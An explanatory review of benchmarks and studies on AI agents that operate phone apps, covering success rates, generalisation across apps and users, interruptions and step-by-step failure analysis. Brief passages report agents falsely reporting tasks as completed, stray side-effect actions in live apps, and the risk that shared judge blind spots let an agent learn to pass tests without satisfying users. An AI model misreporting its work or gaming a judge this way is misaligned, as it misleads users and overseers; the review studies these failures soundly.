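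One entry in the July results may come from a different test. Alibaba lists a small StepFun model, GELab-Zero-4B-preview, at 73.4% on AndroidDaily. StepFun's *Local-Deployable GELab-Zero-4B Masters Android Apps* gives the same figure for the model on AndroidDaily's static test, in which the model sees a recorded screen and predicts only the next action. That is much easier than finishing a task. For example, the 8B model in the *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) predicted 89.9% of single actions correctly but completed only 52.5% of the 235 full tasks in an earlier version of AndroidDaily, which the report introduced. The matching figures are a reason to trust the AndroidDaily column less than the MobileWorld-Real column, though they don't prove that any other entry is wrong.

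### Tests by other developers

Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on several of these real-phone tests vary widely. In Alibaba's tests, it completed 93.8% of AndroidDaily and 86.2% of MobileWorld-Real. It completed 85% of Xiaomi's RealMobile. *PhoneBuddy* (Tang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 150 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 52% of them.

Tang and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, had people grade the runs and counted a task only if the agent had fully completed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 50% of the tasks in a single app, 48% of those across several apps and 58% of those in WeChat mini-apps, which are small programs that run inside the messaging app. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 38%, 16% and 28%, respectively. The agents had up to 50 steps, and the harness executed one action at a time.

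AutoJudge matched the experts closely, so human grading alone is unlikely to explain the gap of more than thirty points between this test and MobileWorld-Real. Differences in the tasks and the harness probably explain more of it.

The tests also rank models differently. Tencent's small PhoneBuddy model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62% to 50% on single-app tasks in Tencent's own test, but scored 53.5% on MobileWorld-Real, almost 33 points behind Gemini. Tencent's test had only 50 single-app tasks, so PhoneBuddy's lead there amounts to six tasks. A developer's own model may also benefit from tasks, apps and a harness that the developer knows well, as with Alibaba and the simulated MobileWorld.

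The same concern applies to Alibaba's MobileWorld-Real. The company kept the benchmark's tasks and trajectories out of its training data, which rules out simple memorisation, but it used the same system of phones for training and testing. The agent had probably practised in many of the apps Alibaba then tested it in. That practice helps people who use those apps, but it makes the results a weaker guide to how the agent would do in an unfamiliar app.

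### Training on more than 100 phones

Alibaba's system has over 100 physical phones and more than 150 apps. By comparison, *MobileBench-OL* (2026) describes a test platform with three phones, each with 80 apps and real, verified accounts. Training at Alibaba's scale requires a good deal of machinery around the phones:

1. A scheduler keeps track of which phones, apps, accounts and network connections are working, and assigns each task to a suitable phone.
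2. The phone can run several apps at once on virtual displays, each under the control of a separate copy of the agent. This increased the number of runs the system could complete about twentyfold.
3. If the agent needs missing information, approval for a payment or help with a CAPTCHA, it turns to a simulated user.
4. A model judge reviews the trajectory and decides whether the agent succeeded, the agent failed or the environment failed.
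5. Validated trajectories go into the training data. A faulty phone stays out of use until someone has inspected it.

The model first learned from successful steps in recorded runs, and then from rewards for individual actions, chosen to correct errors it often repeated. In the last stage, it attempted each task several times, and training made the choices from successful attempts more likely. Tasks it always completed or always failed gave no training signal, so the team concentrated on tasks with mixed results.

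Much of the training still took place in simulation. The team could run up to 10,000 simulated environments at once, far more than its phones could provide. But it argues that simulation alone leaves out too many of the interruptions and changes that agents meet in real apps.

To support this, the team reviewed every failed run by Qwen 3.7 Plus, a general model, on the two real-phone benchmarks. It attributed 52% of the failures to features that simulators rarely reproduce:

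- In 24.7% of the failures, the model misread the state of the screen. For example, it took the grey hint text in an empty search box for text someone had entered, and kept trying to delete it.
- In 18.2%, advertisements, paywalls, CAPTCHAs or blank pages threw it off course.
- In 9.1%, it could not set a scroll wheel, slider or date picker, because it swiped by the same amount each time and kept overshooting.

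Another 40% came from weaknesses that the team also blamed on simulated training, such as failing to find a deeply buried function or repeating an action that had no effect.

This is good evidence of what goes wrong but weaker evidence of why. Developers could build hint text and date pickers into a simulator, and Alibaba's team has built more realistic simulated apps that it had not yet used in training. The leading general models also scored 85% to 89% on MobileWorld-Real. If they had little practice on physical phones, as the team supposes of most models, most of these tasks can be done without it.

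Tang and colleagues tested this more directly by taking one small model that had learned from recorded runs and training it further in two ways, once with real apps only and once with an equal mix of real and imitation apps. Before this, the model completed 36.7% of the 150 real-phone tasks. Training with real apps alone raised that to 40.7%, and training with the mix raised it to 45.3%. The model trained with the mix also scored highest on AndroidWorld.

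Successive versions differ by only six or seven tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The team also did not test training on imitation apps alone, which would have shown whether the model needed the real ones. Neither kind of training helped on tasks that span several apps. The success rate on those tasks was 22% before and 18% after the mixed training, perhaps because the imitation tasks mostly stayed within one app.

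On real phones, Alibaba's team used a model judge to decide which trajectories were good enough to learn from, and a similar judge graded the benchmark. If both judges miss the same errors, such as a wrong size or colour, the agent could learn behaviour that passes the test without satisfying the user. The comparison with human experts makes a large effect less likely, but human grading of Qwen-UI-Agent's own benchmark runs would be a better check.

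### What 92.2% would mean for a user

The MobileWorld-Real score excludes runs that hit environment errors, such as an expired login or a service outage, although for a user the request would still have failed.

If a share e of all attempts ends in environment errors, the success rate the user sees is the published score multiplied by (1 − e).

If 10% of attempts failed because of the environment, 100 out of 1,000 requests would fail for that reason. The agent would complete 92.2% of the other 900, or about 830, so the user would see a success rate of about 83%.

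In the check of AutoJudge, human experts attributed 29 of the 666 runs, or 4.4%, to the environment, which gives a rough idea of the real share. If the same share applied to the benchmark run, the score of 92.2% would fall to about 88%. AutoJudge recognised 19 of the 29 cases and counted nine of the others as failures of the agent, which makes the published score slightly lower than it should be under the benchmark's own rule.

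A user's share could well be higher than 4.4%. Alibaba's scheduler avoids faulty phones and can move a task to another phone when something breaks. A user has only one phone, one account and whatever connection is available. The share could also be lower, because a research phone that operates apps all day may trigger more CAPTCHAs than an ordinary user's phone.

The simulated user also makes the scores harder to interpret. Some tasks deliberately leave out information, and the agent has to notice this and ask the user for it. Others need the user to take over, for instance to get past a CAPTCHA. The success rate does not separate tasks the agent finished alone from those it finished with help. The simulated user is also always available, but a real user may have put the phone away, expecting the errand to be done.

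MobileWorld-Real excludes tasks that depend on a particular past order, the existing contents of a cart or a specific bank card, because testers can't reliably restore these conditions for the next run. This rules out everyday requests like "order the same groceries as last week" or "return the shoes I bought on Monday". AndroidDaily does include purchases and bookings, but its guidelines are partly meant to keep agents from completing irreversible actions such as a final payment. A pass on a shopping task may therefore mean that the agent reached the payment page and stopped. That would be the right place to stop for many users, but it leaves the payment itself untested.

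Neither benchmark reports the share of tasks an agent completes on every run or for every user, so the scores don't show whether an agent would succeed again next week or in another person's account. Sui and colleagues ran each task once per model because a single attempt could take 40 minutes, and they used research accounts they had prepared in advance. They regard the absolute scores as a snapshot because the apps keep changing.

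## Experiments that change the app, the user or the screen

Most benchmarks test each task in one app, with one set of user content, on a screen that changes only when the agent acts. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the agent can do the same task in other conditions. To test this, several research groups have kept the request the same and changed the app, the user's content or the appearance of the screen.

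### The same task in different apps

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnyAppBench, a benchmark of 100 task templates, ten for each of ten kinds of app: to-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars, text messages, file managers, maps, contacts and clocks. Agents attempt each task in every app of the matching kind, which gives 520 combinations of task and app across 52 apps. AndroidWorld supplied 11 of the apps and 48 of the tasks, and the team added the rest.

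"Set an alarm for 6:00 PM", for example, is the same task in every clock app, and it succeeds if an active alarm exists for that time. Clock apps store their alarms differently, so the team wrote a separate checking program for each combination of task and app, but kept each task's condition for success the same across apps. A person also had to be able to finish each task using only the six actions available to the agent: tap, long press, swipe, type, press a key and wait.

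The team tested 13 agents, with three runs per combination. Eleven worked from the instruction alone, and the other two paired a general model with a separate model for grounding. The 11 agents completed 38.7% of the tasks in the original AndroidWorld apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a drop of 11.4 percentage points. All 13 agents did worse in the new apps, both on the tasks inherited from AndroidWorld and on the added ones. These are some of the results on the inherited tasks:

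| Agent | Original apps | New apps | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | −29.0 |
| UI Voyager (4B) | 53.9% | 28.6% | −25.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | −18.6 |
| MAI-UI (8B) | 42.5% | 28.8% | −13.7 |
| UI-Venus (7B) | 25.1% | 22.5% | −2.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell by the most percentage points, but it also started highest. It lost about a third of its original rate, compared with nearly half for UI Voyager, and still did better in the new apps than eight of the other 12 agents did in the original ones. UI-Venus's rate barely dropped because it was already failing three quarters of the tasks.

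Some agents may have trained on AndroidWorld's tasks. UI Voyager seems to be one of them. Within the original apps, it completed 53.9% of the inherited tasks but only 23.2% of the added ones, although the two sets were about equally hard for the 13 agents on average. Such training can't explain the overall drop, because it was about as large on the added tasks (13.8 points) as on the inherited ones (13.3 points).

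Familiarity with the original apps could still explain part of the difference in success, but those apps could also be easier to use. Tran and colleagues chose new apps with varied layouts and left out near-duplicates, and they did not measure how often or how quickly people succeed in each app. The experiment therefore shows that success depends heavily on the app, but not that the agents had memorised the original ones.

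The size of the drop varied a great deal. This table gives the average success rate of all 13 agents on the inherited tasks for five kinds of app:

| Kind of app | Original app | Best new app | Worst new app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 81% | 76% | 65% |
| Contacts | 85% | 63% | 9% |
| File management | 60% | 65% | 33% |
| Personal finance | 57% | 42% | 26% |
| Calendar | 36% | 44% | 15% |

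For file management and calendars, the agents did better in one of the new apps than in the original. On AppSim-Bench, too, success depended heavily on the app.

In one pair of runs, the agent, using GPT-5.1, had to create a contact for Jack White with a given phone number and mark it as a favourite. In Google Contacts, it filled in the fields, saved the contact and pressed the star. In Right Contact, it entered the name and number correctly but never finished saving the contact and marking it as a favourite, which are the steps where the two apps differ.

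### Why a list of sub-goals barely helps

Tran and colleagues tested whether agents fail in new apps because they lose track of what to do, in which case a written plan should help. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro break each instruction into a short list of sub-goals without seeing the app. For the Jack White task, the list might be to open the contacts app, start a new contact, enter the name and number, save it and mark it as a favourite. Five small open models then attempted the tasks with and without these lists.

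The lists raised the success rate from 37.8% to 40.9% for text messages, file managers, maps, contacts and clocks, but lowered it from 18.3% to 14.8% for to-do lists, notes, finance, music and calendars. Across all 5,165 pairs of runs, the lists turned 402 failures into successes and 431 successes into failures, so the overall effect was close to zero.

The likely reason is that the lists contain information the agent can usually work out for itself. The step "Mark it as a favourite", for example, leaves out whether the star is on the contact's page, behind a menu or visible only after saving. In the five kinds of app where the lists helped, they helped more in the original apps (6.2 points) than in the new ones (2.3 points). This fits the explanation, but the difference is too uncertain to rely on. The success rate rose by 22 points in Google Contacts but fell by 15 points in another contacts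 app, Simple Contacts Pro SE. A general list may do harm when an app combines two of the steps or puts them in a different order.

The team did not try the lists on stronger agents, and a different list might have worked better, particularly one written after looking at the app.

Tran and colleagues also had two model judges assign each failed run one of six causes, but the judges agreed only 26% of the time. One attributed most failures to planning, and the other attributed most to grounding and the execution of actions. Both found relatively more trouble with operating the interface in the new apps. This agrees with the sub-goal experiment but adds little support to it, because the judges were so inconsistent.

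### The same app with another user's content

Two people using the same app rarely see the same screen. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 21,437 recordings for *FingerTip 20K* from 95 people using 506 apps on their own Android phones. Over a month, the participants noted what they wanted to do, then did it while an app recorded their screens and actions. People in different age groups tended to take different steps towards similar goals.

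Park and colleagues tested six open models on most of these recordings, which they divided into about 60,000 stretches of activity on a single screen. Of these stretches, 86% contained text that appeared for only one user of that app, such as a shop's name or an order's price. The models' success rate was about five points lower on these stretches than on the others. In one case, a user wanted to check on a delivery, and a model chose the shop's name instead of the "Track package" button. But the tasks and apps also differed between the two groups, so the personal content may not have caused the whole gap.

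The team therefore built a controlled test called PAIR. It ranks posts, videos, places and other items by how well they match a fictional user's interests, then puts the best matches into simulated versions of ten apps, including Reddit, Spotify, WeChat and Maps. A user interested in gardening gets a Reddit feed full of gardening posts. The buttons and menus stay the same for everyone.

There are 30 basic tasks, such as opening a post or replying to a chat. Each comes in four versions. The item to find is either the same for every user or drawn from the user's own content, and the instruction either names it exactly or describes it. Ten users and 120 versions give 1,200 attempts per model:

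| Model | Success rate | All-user success |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone (9B) | 53.7% | 21.7% |
| MAI-UI (8B) | 53.4% | 25.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-Think (8B) | 49.5% | 16.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 (7B) | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL (30B) | 47.6% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 47.5% | 22.5% |

All-user success is low because an agent tends to fail on different tasks for different users, not because one or two users are unusually difficult. Averaged over the six models, the success rate for individual users ranged only from 43.8% to 53.1%. Park and colleagues ran the models on settings that remove most of the randomness from their answers, so chance should account for less of the variation in which tasks fail than it would in ordinary use.

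Some of the variation arises because requests involving users' own content name or describe a different item for each user, and some items are easier to find than others. But results also differed between users when the instruction and the item were identical.

The models completed 59.3% of the tasks when the instruction named the item and 40.7% when it only described it. They also did worse at individual stages of a task that involved personal content, by about 12 points on average. The difficulty was often choosing the wrong item:

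- On Reddit, the larger Qwen3-VL model was looking for a particular post further down the feed. It opened another post with a similar title instead of continuing to scroll.
- On Bilibili, a Chinese video service, the video that GUI-Owl needed was already on the screen, but it opened a different one from the same list.

Both instructions named the item exactly. These errors were more common before the right item came into view, and also when the item came from the user's own content. Personalisation probably makes such mistakes more likely, because it fills a list with similar items. The agent then has to reject a close match and keep scrolling, though nothing on the screen shows whether the right item is further down.

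In this experiment, Park and colleagues tested small models that developers might run on or near a phone. They did not test the most capable general models, so the all-user success of leading assistants is unknown.

### Training on differences between users

Park and colleagues also tried to train the 8B version of Qwen3-VL to be more consistent. They first trained it on 477 successful demonstrations covering eight other fictional users. This raised its average success rate on the ten test users from 47.5% to 55.1%, but its all-user success fell slightly, from 22.5% to 20.0%.

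The second stage, called RePAIR, uses the differences between users as the training signal:

1. The model attempts the same kind of task twice for each of two users.
2. Each attempt receives a score of 1 or 0 for every stage that involves personal content.
3. The training program compares each score with the average of the four attempts. If both attempts for one user pass a stage and both attempts for the other fail it, the adjusted scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A stage that all four pass counts as zero, because it contains nothing to learn from.
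4. The program averages the adjusted scores over the stages. With one stage of each kind, the attempts receive 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. It then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

RePAIR raised the success rate to 64.5% and all-user success to 27.5%. Most of the gain seems to depend on training with a variety of users. With the same number of rounds but only one training user, the success rate was about 56%, hardly better than after the demonstrations.

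The improvement in all-user success is still small. The trained model completed 33 of the 120 versions for every user, compared with 27 for the original model. The team chose the training tasks partly based on earlier models' results with the test users, which may have made the gain look larger than it would be elsewhere, although the trained model had never practised with those users. Training and testing both took place in simulated apps.

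### Pop-ups, permission requests and crashes

Screens also change when something interrupts the task. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 152 tasks in eight commercial Android apps, including Amazon, Facebook and Google Maps. Its software monitors the text on the screen and triggers an interruption when certain words appear, such as those on a map app's navigation page. The interruptions include low-battery warnings, lost connections, permission requests, update prompts and crashes.

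When the map app Amap asks for access to the user's location, accepting sends the agent to the phone's settings and refusing closes the app. Either way, the agent then has to get back to the task.

| Model | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 69.1% | 46.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI (8B) | 59.9% | 27.0% |
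| UI-TARS-1.5 (72B) | 50.7% | 39.5% |

For each model, Chen and colleagues also report how many of the tasks it solved without interruptions were solved again with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 90 of 122 again, or 74%. It also solved 14 of the 30 tasks it had failed without interruptions. Interruptions are unlikely to have helped that often, so much of the change was probably ordinary variation between runs. The net loss of 18 tasks, or about 12 percentage points, is therefore a better estimate of the harm than the 32 tasks the model no longer solved.

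Agents usually dealt with a pop-up by closing it. To see what happened when they couldn't, the team removed the easy option, for example by leaving only "Install Now" on an update prompt. On tasks it could do without interruptions, Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 96% of the time when the pop-up had two buttons and 41% when it had only the harder one. AgentCPM-GUI's rates were 82% and 9%. Many interruptions on a real phone are of the harder kind, such as an expired login, which the agent can't clear by pressing "Close".

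An agent using GPT-4o made a subtler error when an app crashed after it had typed a search term. It reopened the app and returned to the search page, but pressed the search button without retyping the term. It relied on its record of past actions, which showed that the term had been entered, even though the search box now held a suggestion from the app. Such a record helps an agent remember what it has read, but can mislead it after a restart.

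The drops look worse in Yang, Song and colleagues' *GUI-Robust* (2025), which covers websites and Windows programs instead of phones. UI-TARS-1.5 (7B) completed 21.6% of ordinary tasks and 4.7% of tasks with problems such as advertisements, login pages, CAPTCHAs and slow loading. But the two groups contained different tasks, and an agent passed only if every action and location matched one recorded path, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents would recover in practice.

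In one failure, UI-TARS met an unexpected login page and chose the link to the site it was already trying to reach, which would have led back to the login page indefinitely. It should have asked the user for help, which is one of the actions *GUI-Robust* allows. An assistant that recognises when it needs the user to take over can still finish the errand, as long as the user is available.

### Zoom, layout, language and app updates

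Small visual changes can matter even when nothing interrupts the agent. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three related 7B models on just one kind of step, finding the right place to click on a web page. The models were given the same 390 steps in four versions: the original page, the page at 70% zoom, the page with smaller text, and the page with different styling and rearranged buttons.

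Zooming out lowered accuracy by three to eight percentage points. When the instruction named the element directly, the accuracy of the best model, GTA1, fell from 92.8% to 89.2%. Over ten clicks that all had to be right, that drop would reduce the chance of success from about 47% to 32%.

Changing the styling had almost no effect on average accuracy, but it changed whether the answer was right in about 15% of cases. Of these, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that a redesign was harmless, even though a button that used to work for a user might no longer do so.

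Accuracy depended far more on how the instruction identified the element than on how the page looked. It fell by 27 to 56 points when the instruction gave the element's position, as in "the button above 'Email'", instead of its name. Agents that plan in words and pass the instruction to a separate grounding model could have this problem whenever a screen has several unlabelled or identical buttons.

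UI-TARS became less accurate when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on up to 25,000 examples from altered pages, using a method that adjusts only a small part of the model. RePAIR worked better, but it used a different training method, model and task, so the two results do not show which kind of variation is easier to learn.

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) tested agents on whole tasks. They wrote six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, and varied the theme, font and content, with one version in German. Seven agents attempted 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs. The small model Kimi-VL-3B's success rate varied most, from 63% in one version of the apps to 4% in another. These apps run in a browser, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* points out that they lack the depth of commercial products.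 The experiment shows that weak agents can be very sensitive to presentation, but it provides less evidence about strong agents on phones.

There is little evidence on how language and screen size affect assistants on phones. The most direct test is still the small one by Gong and colleagues, which included a Chinese instruction and a tablet screen. Ullrich and colleagues also mention B-MoCA, an Android benchmark that randomises device settings.

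App updates are even harder to assess. Tran and colleagues describe TransBench, a benchmark that compares versions of the same app, but it tests grounding on still screenshots, not complete tasks. AnyAppBench uses fixed versions of its apps to keep results comparable. A test that repeats complete tasks before and after real updates would matter a great deal to users, because apps update automatically and an assistant may face a new layout in a task it completed last week.

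### How much is due to the harness and the models

Many of the success rates in these experiments are low partly because of the interface changes, but the choice of models also matters a lot. Nine of the 11 agents behind AnyAppBench's main result use open models, several of them small. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed about 80% of the tasks in the original apps, roughly twice the group's average. The pop-up tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and none of these experiments included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 or anything newer.

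The harness can affect success more than interruptions do. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the model normally chose an action and the harness looked up the exact coordinates in a file describing the screen. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to work out the coordinates from the screenshot, its success rate without interruptions fell from 80% to 45%, a drop almost three times as large as the one caused by interruptions.

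Some very low scores probably reflect a mismatch between the model and the harness. In *GUI-Robust*, Qwen2.5-VL (7B) found the right element only 4.8% of the time. In *GUI-Perturbed*, the same model found 86.9% of the elements that the instructions named directly. The pages were different, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. A harness that misread the model's coordinates would produce a very low score like the one in *GUI-Robust*.

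Comparing two conditions in the same harness removes much of this problem, but only if the harness works equally well in both. In AnyAppBench, it apparently did not. In a new clock app called Chrono, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed every run, while MAI-UI, a much smaller model, completed most of them. With a separate grounding model, Gemini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, so it could work out how to set an alarm or start a timer but had trouble turning its decisions into working taps.

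Failures like these explain only a small part of the drop. Chrono is one of 41 new apps, and Gemini had similar trouble in one other clock app. If Gemini had completed every inherited task in both, its drop would have shrunk from 29 points to about 25. Better grounding fixes particular apps but doesn't make an agent equally good in all of them. Across all the apps, the grounding model reduced Gemini's drop on the inherited tasks to 12.8 points but increased its drop on the added tasks from 20.1 to 27.3.

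The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to the performance of today's best assistants, but the differences between apps are harder to dismiss. Tran and colleagues found them in every agent they tested, including the strongest. The high scores that newer agents reach in live apps don't rule out such differences, because an agent can complete nine in ten tasks across a hundred apps and still fail regularly in a few of them.

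## Step-by-step analysis of how runs fail

An agent can do well on average but keep failing in a few apps, and its success rate does not show why. To find out, researchers go through whole trajectories and label what happened at each step. Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count causes differently. For example, *MobileWeave* (2026) gives each failed run one cause, the earliest error that the model never corrects, while *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* allows several causes per run.

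### Following runs on a map of the app

*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared each run with a map of the app. Its benchmark, GraceBench, has 169 tasks in ten apps, including TikTok, Rednote and Amap, and uses physical Android phones. Eleven models attempted every task twice, once from a short request and once from step-by-step instructions, for a total of 3,718 runs.

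To make the maps, an AI agent explored each app and recorded its screens and the actions that led from one to another. The team merged duplicates and reviewed the results by hand, which left 2,909 distinct screens. For each task, they marked the routes from the starting screen to the goal, including alternatives. The tasks end before any payment, order or account change.

The scoring works like this:

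1. The test software records a video of the phone's screen throughout the run and cuts it into one clip per action.
2. A model matches the screens before and after each action to places on the map.
3. It labels the action as on the path, without effect, off the path (a deviation) or back onto the path (a recovery).
4. Repeated actions that make no progress count as a loop.

The deviation rate is the share of actions that leave the agent off the path. Loop burden is the share of steps spent in loops, counting only runs that contain a loop. Recovery ability is the average score across all departures from the path, where each departure scores 1 divided by the number of steps the agent takes to return, or 0 if it never does. If an agent leaves the path three times, returning after one step the first time, after two steps the second time and never the third time, its recovery ability is (1 + 0.5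 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

Human experts checked 3,487 of the labelled steps without seeing the model's labels. Agreement ranged from 0.77 to 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts did not check the verdicts on whether a task had succeeded.

These are the results for six of the models when they worked from short requests:

| Model | Success rate | Deviation rate | Departures recovered | Recovery ability |
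|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 18.6% | 58% | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.7% | 13.0% | 71% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.7% | 27.5% | 60% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.9% | 21.4% | 86% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 24.6% | 80% | 0.67 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 (7B) | 15.4% | 50.9% | 80% | 0.60 |

Of the 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51.24%) contained at least one deviation or loop. Often this only wastes the user's time, but in a live app the agent can also like a post or follow a stranger with a stray tap. GraceBench does not count such side effects. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated benchmark, reports them separately from success, along with runs in which the agent reaches the goal and then keeps acting.

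Loops appeared in about 65% of failed runs and in 21% to 27% of successful ones, depending on the instructions. They may be as much a symptom of failure as a cause, since an agent that can't find the right button often starts repeating itself.

### Why the most successful model recovered least

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate and the lowest recovery ability with both kinds of instruction. GraceBench scores each agent only on the mistakes it makes, so this result does not prove that Sol is worse at correcting mistakes. Sol strays from the path less often than most of the other models, so its departures may be harder to undo. UI-TARS is off the path in half of its actions, and many of its departures may be trivial.

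Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by restoring the same recorded errors for every agent. They did not test Sol, but they also found that success and recovery are only loosely related. FinalRun completed 66% of the tasks from a clean start and 44% when it took over after an error. Gemini Flash 3.8 in a basic harness did worse than FinalRun from a clean start (51%) but better after an error (54%). Letting a model reason at length before acting did not reliably improve recovery. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Terra's recovery rate from 28% to 45% but lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's from 41% to 28%.

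Getting back on the path does seem to help. In GraceBench, Zhang and colleagues compared runs that had strayed at a similar point in the same task. Of those that returned within three actions, 26% went on to succeed, compared with 13% of the others. But even among runs that recovered from every departure, only 31% succeeded.

The limit of 15 actions affects all of these figures. The reference routes average seven steps, which leaves an agent about eight spare actions, but the longest route takes all 15 and leaves none. The limit therefore penalises agents that take detours but would eventually finish. Qwen3.8-Max completed 31% of the tasks from short requests but 67% of the tasks in GMA, where it had 150 steps and did better than Sol. The tasks were also different, so the limit may explain only part of that gap.

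The limit probably makes the 51.24% figure too low, because some runs with long detours would have succeeded with more time. It also lowers the recovery scores, since an agent that strays near the end has few actions left to get back on track.

Step-by-step instructions did not help the agents complete more tasks. The deviation rate fell by about five percentage points, but the agents completed 639 of 1,859 tasks, compared with 655 when given short requests. In AnyAppBench, written sub-goals also had almost no overall effect. Lack of a plan was evidently not the main obstacle in either test.

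### Failures to reach the app and failures to choose the right action

*Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, by a different Zhang and colleagues, examines the logs of all 300 runs on DailyDroid, its benchmark of 75 everyday tasks. Each of two models attempted every task twice, once with a text description of the screen and once with the text plus a screenshot. The paper separates system-level failures, in which the harness could not read or operate the app and the run had to stop early, from agent-level failures, which arose later in runs that could otherwise continue.

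| Outcome (75 runs each) | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, text + screenshot | o4-mini, text | o4-mini, text + screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 24 | 22 | 25 |
| System-level failure | 32 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| Agent-level failure | 23 | 19 | 24 | 20 |
| – wrong choice of action | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| – ran out of steps | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

(The last two rows are the parts of the agent-level failures that changed most.)

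Moving from GPT-4o with text to o4-mini with screenshots reduced wrong choices from ten to three, but added only five successes. The number of system-level failures hardly changed, and more runs reached the ten-step limit. The team found that GPT-4o tended to persist with a mistake, while o4-mini backtracked and tried again, which used up its steps. A higher limit might have turned some of those failures into successes.

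Screenshots helped when the important information was visual. In one task, the agent had to make a phone call and then hang up. It could not find the hang-up button from the text alone, but it recognised the red icon in the screenshot.

Other errors involved how individual apps work. To set a timer for 25 minutes, the agent entered the 5 before the 2. In the contacts app, it confused the last name and phone number fields.

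These success rates are of little use for judging current assistants, because the models are old and the emulator ran Android 11. But several of the failures still appear in newer studies.

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) examined 105 failed AndroidWorld runs by a simple agent built on a much newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 31 runs, the agent misread the screen or pressed the wrong element. It got stuck in a loop in 20, lost track of completed steps in ten, and in nine it acted as if it had entered text when it had not. This version worked without screenshots, which probably increased perception errors.

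In Alibaba's review of Qwen 3.7 Plus's failures on real phones, 19.5% came from not finding a function deep inside an app, 14.3% from loops and 6.5% from forgetting what the agent had already done. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* reports that the agent ignored part of the request in 73% of failed screen-based runs, often alongside other errors.

*AndroidReality* (2026) describes two failures that are easy to miss in a success rate. Sometimes an action has no effect, but the agent continues as if it had worked. At other times, the agent closes an interruption correctly but then fails a task it can complete when uninterrupted, apparently because it has lost its place in the plan.

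### Six recurring action errors

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists six errors that Alibaba's team saw repeatedly across apps. Other studies supply examples of most of them:

- The agent confuses similar elements. Sui and colleagues told a model to select "pizza" on a screen that had none, and it pressed a picture of scrambled eggs with tomato. When they asked about the same picture as an ordinary question, the model correctly answered that there was no pizza.
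- It gets an order or ranking wrong. A user might ask for the cheapest milk, for example, and the agent might take the first carton in a list sorted by popularity.
- It handles the wrong number of items or only some of them. In a test by Ying and colleagues, the agent filled in an order for two copies when the task asked for three.
- It finishes too early. In DailyDroid, the agent prepared an email with photos but often failed to press the final send button.
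- It repeats an action that isn't working. An earlier version of Qwen-UI-Agent had to create an invitation link in the social app Mastodon. It kept pressing the icon for sharing a profile until it ran out of steps.
- It overlooks a rarely used action, such as a long press or a question to the user. The model in *GUI-Robust* that followed a link on an unexpected login page, when it should have asked for help, made this kind of error.

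These errors are hard to remove with ordinary training data because successful demonstrations contain few examples of how to avoid them. Alibaba's team therefore searched records of earlier runs for the actions that had started each error and had agents create more cases. Training rewarded the model for choosing the right type of action and the right details, such as where to tap, and penalized it for unnecessary repetition and for mistakes with sensitive actions.

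Separate tests for five of the errors gave these success rates:

| Error tested | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Similar elements | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| Order and ranking | 76.6% | 80.4% |
| Incomplete sets | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| Finishing too early | 81.0% | 86.2% |
| Loops | 72.9% | 82.4% |

The improvement was largest for loops. In the Mastodon task, the trained model detected that it was on the wrong page and found another route through the web interface. For rarely used actions, average reward rose from 71.5% to 77.9% but stayed well below the 92.3% for common actions.

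After training, the model still failed 14% to 21% of these tests. The team designed the tests around known weaknesses, so users would see these errors less often in ordinary requests. But a single error is enough to make a task fail, and if the model stops too early, the user may think a message was sent when it wasn't.

### False completions

An agent can report a false completion for several reasons. *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents that work across several devices, divides them into five groups:

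- The agent skipped a required part of the task.
- It confused the devices or put the result in the wrong place.
- The final result was wrong.
- It tried to save, send or submit something but never checked that this had worked.
- It met only some of the conditions across the devices.

In the fourth group, the agent does not distinguish between issuing an action, seeing a screen that looks right, and producing the result. A harness can help by checking each one separately.

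Coati, the agent by Ying and colleagues, does this at several points. It compares the screen before and after each action, and stops trying when the same action keeps failing on an unchanged screen. Before it presses a button such as "Submit order", it asks a fast model whether the screen shows every value the user requested. This check caught the order for two copies, and Coati changed the number to three before submitting the order.

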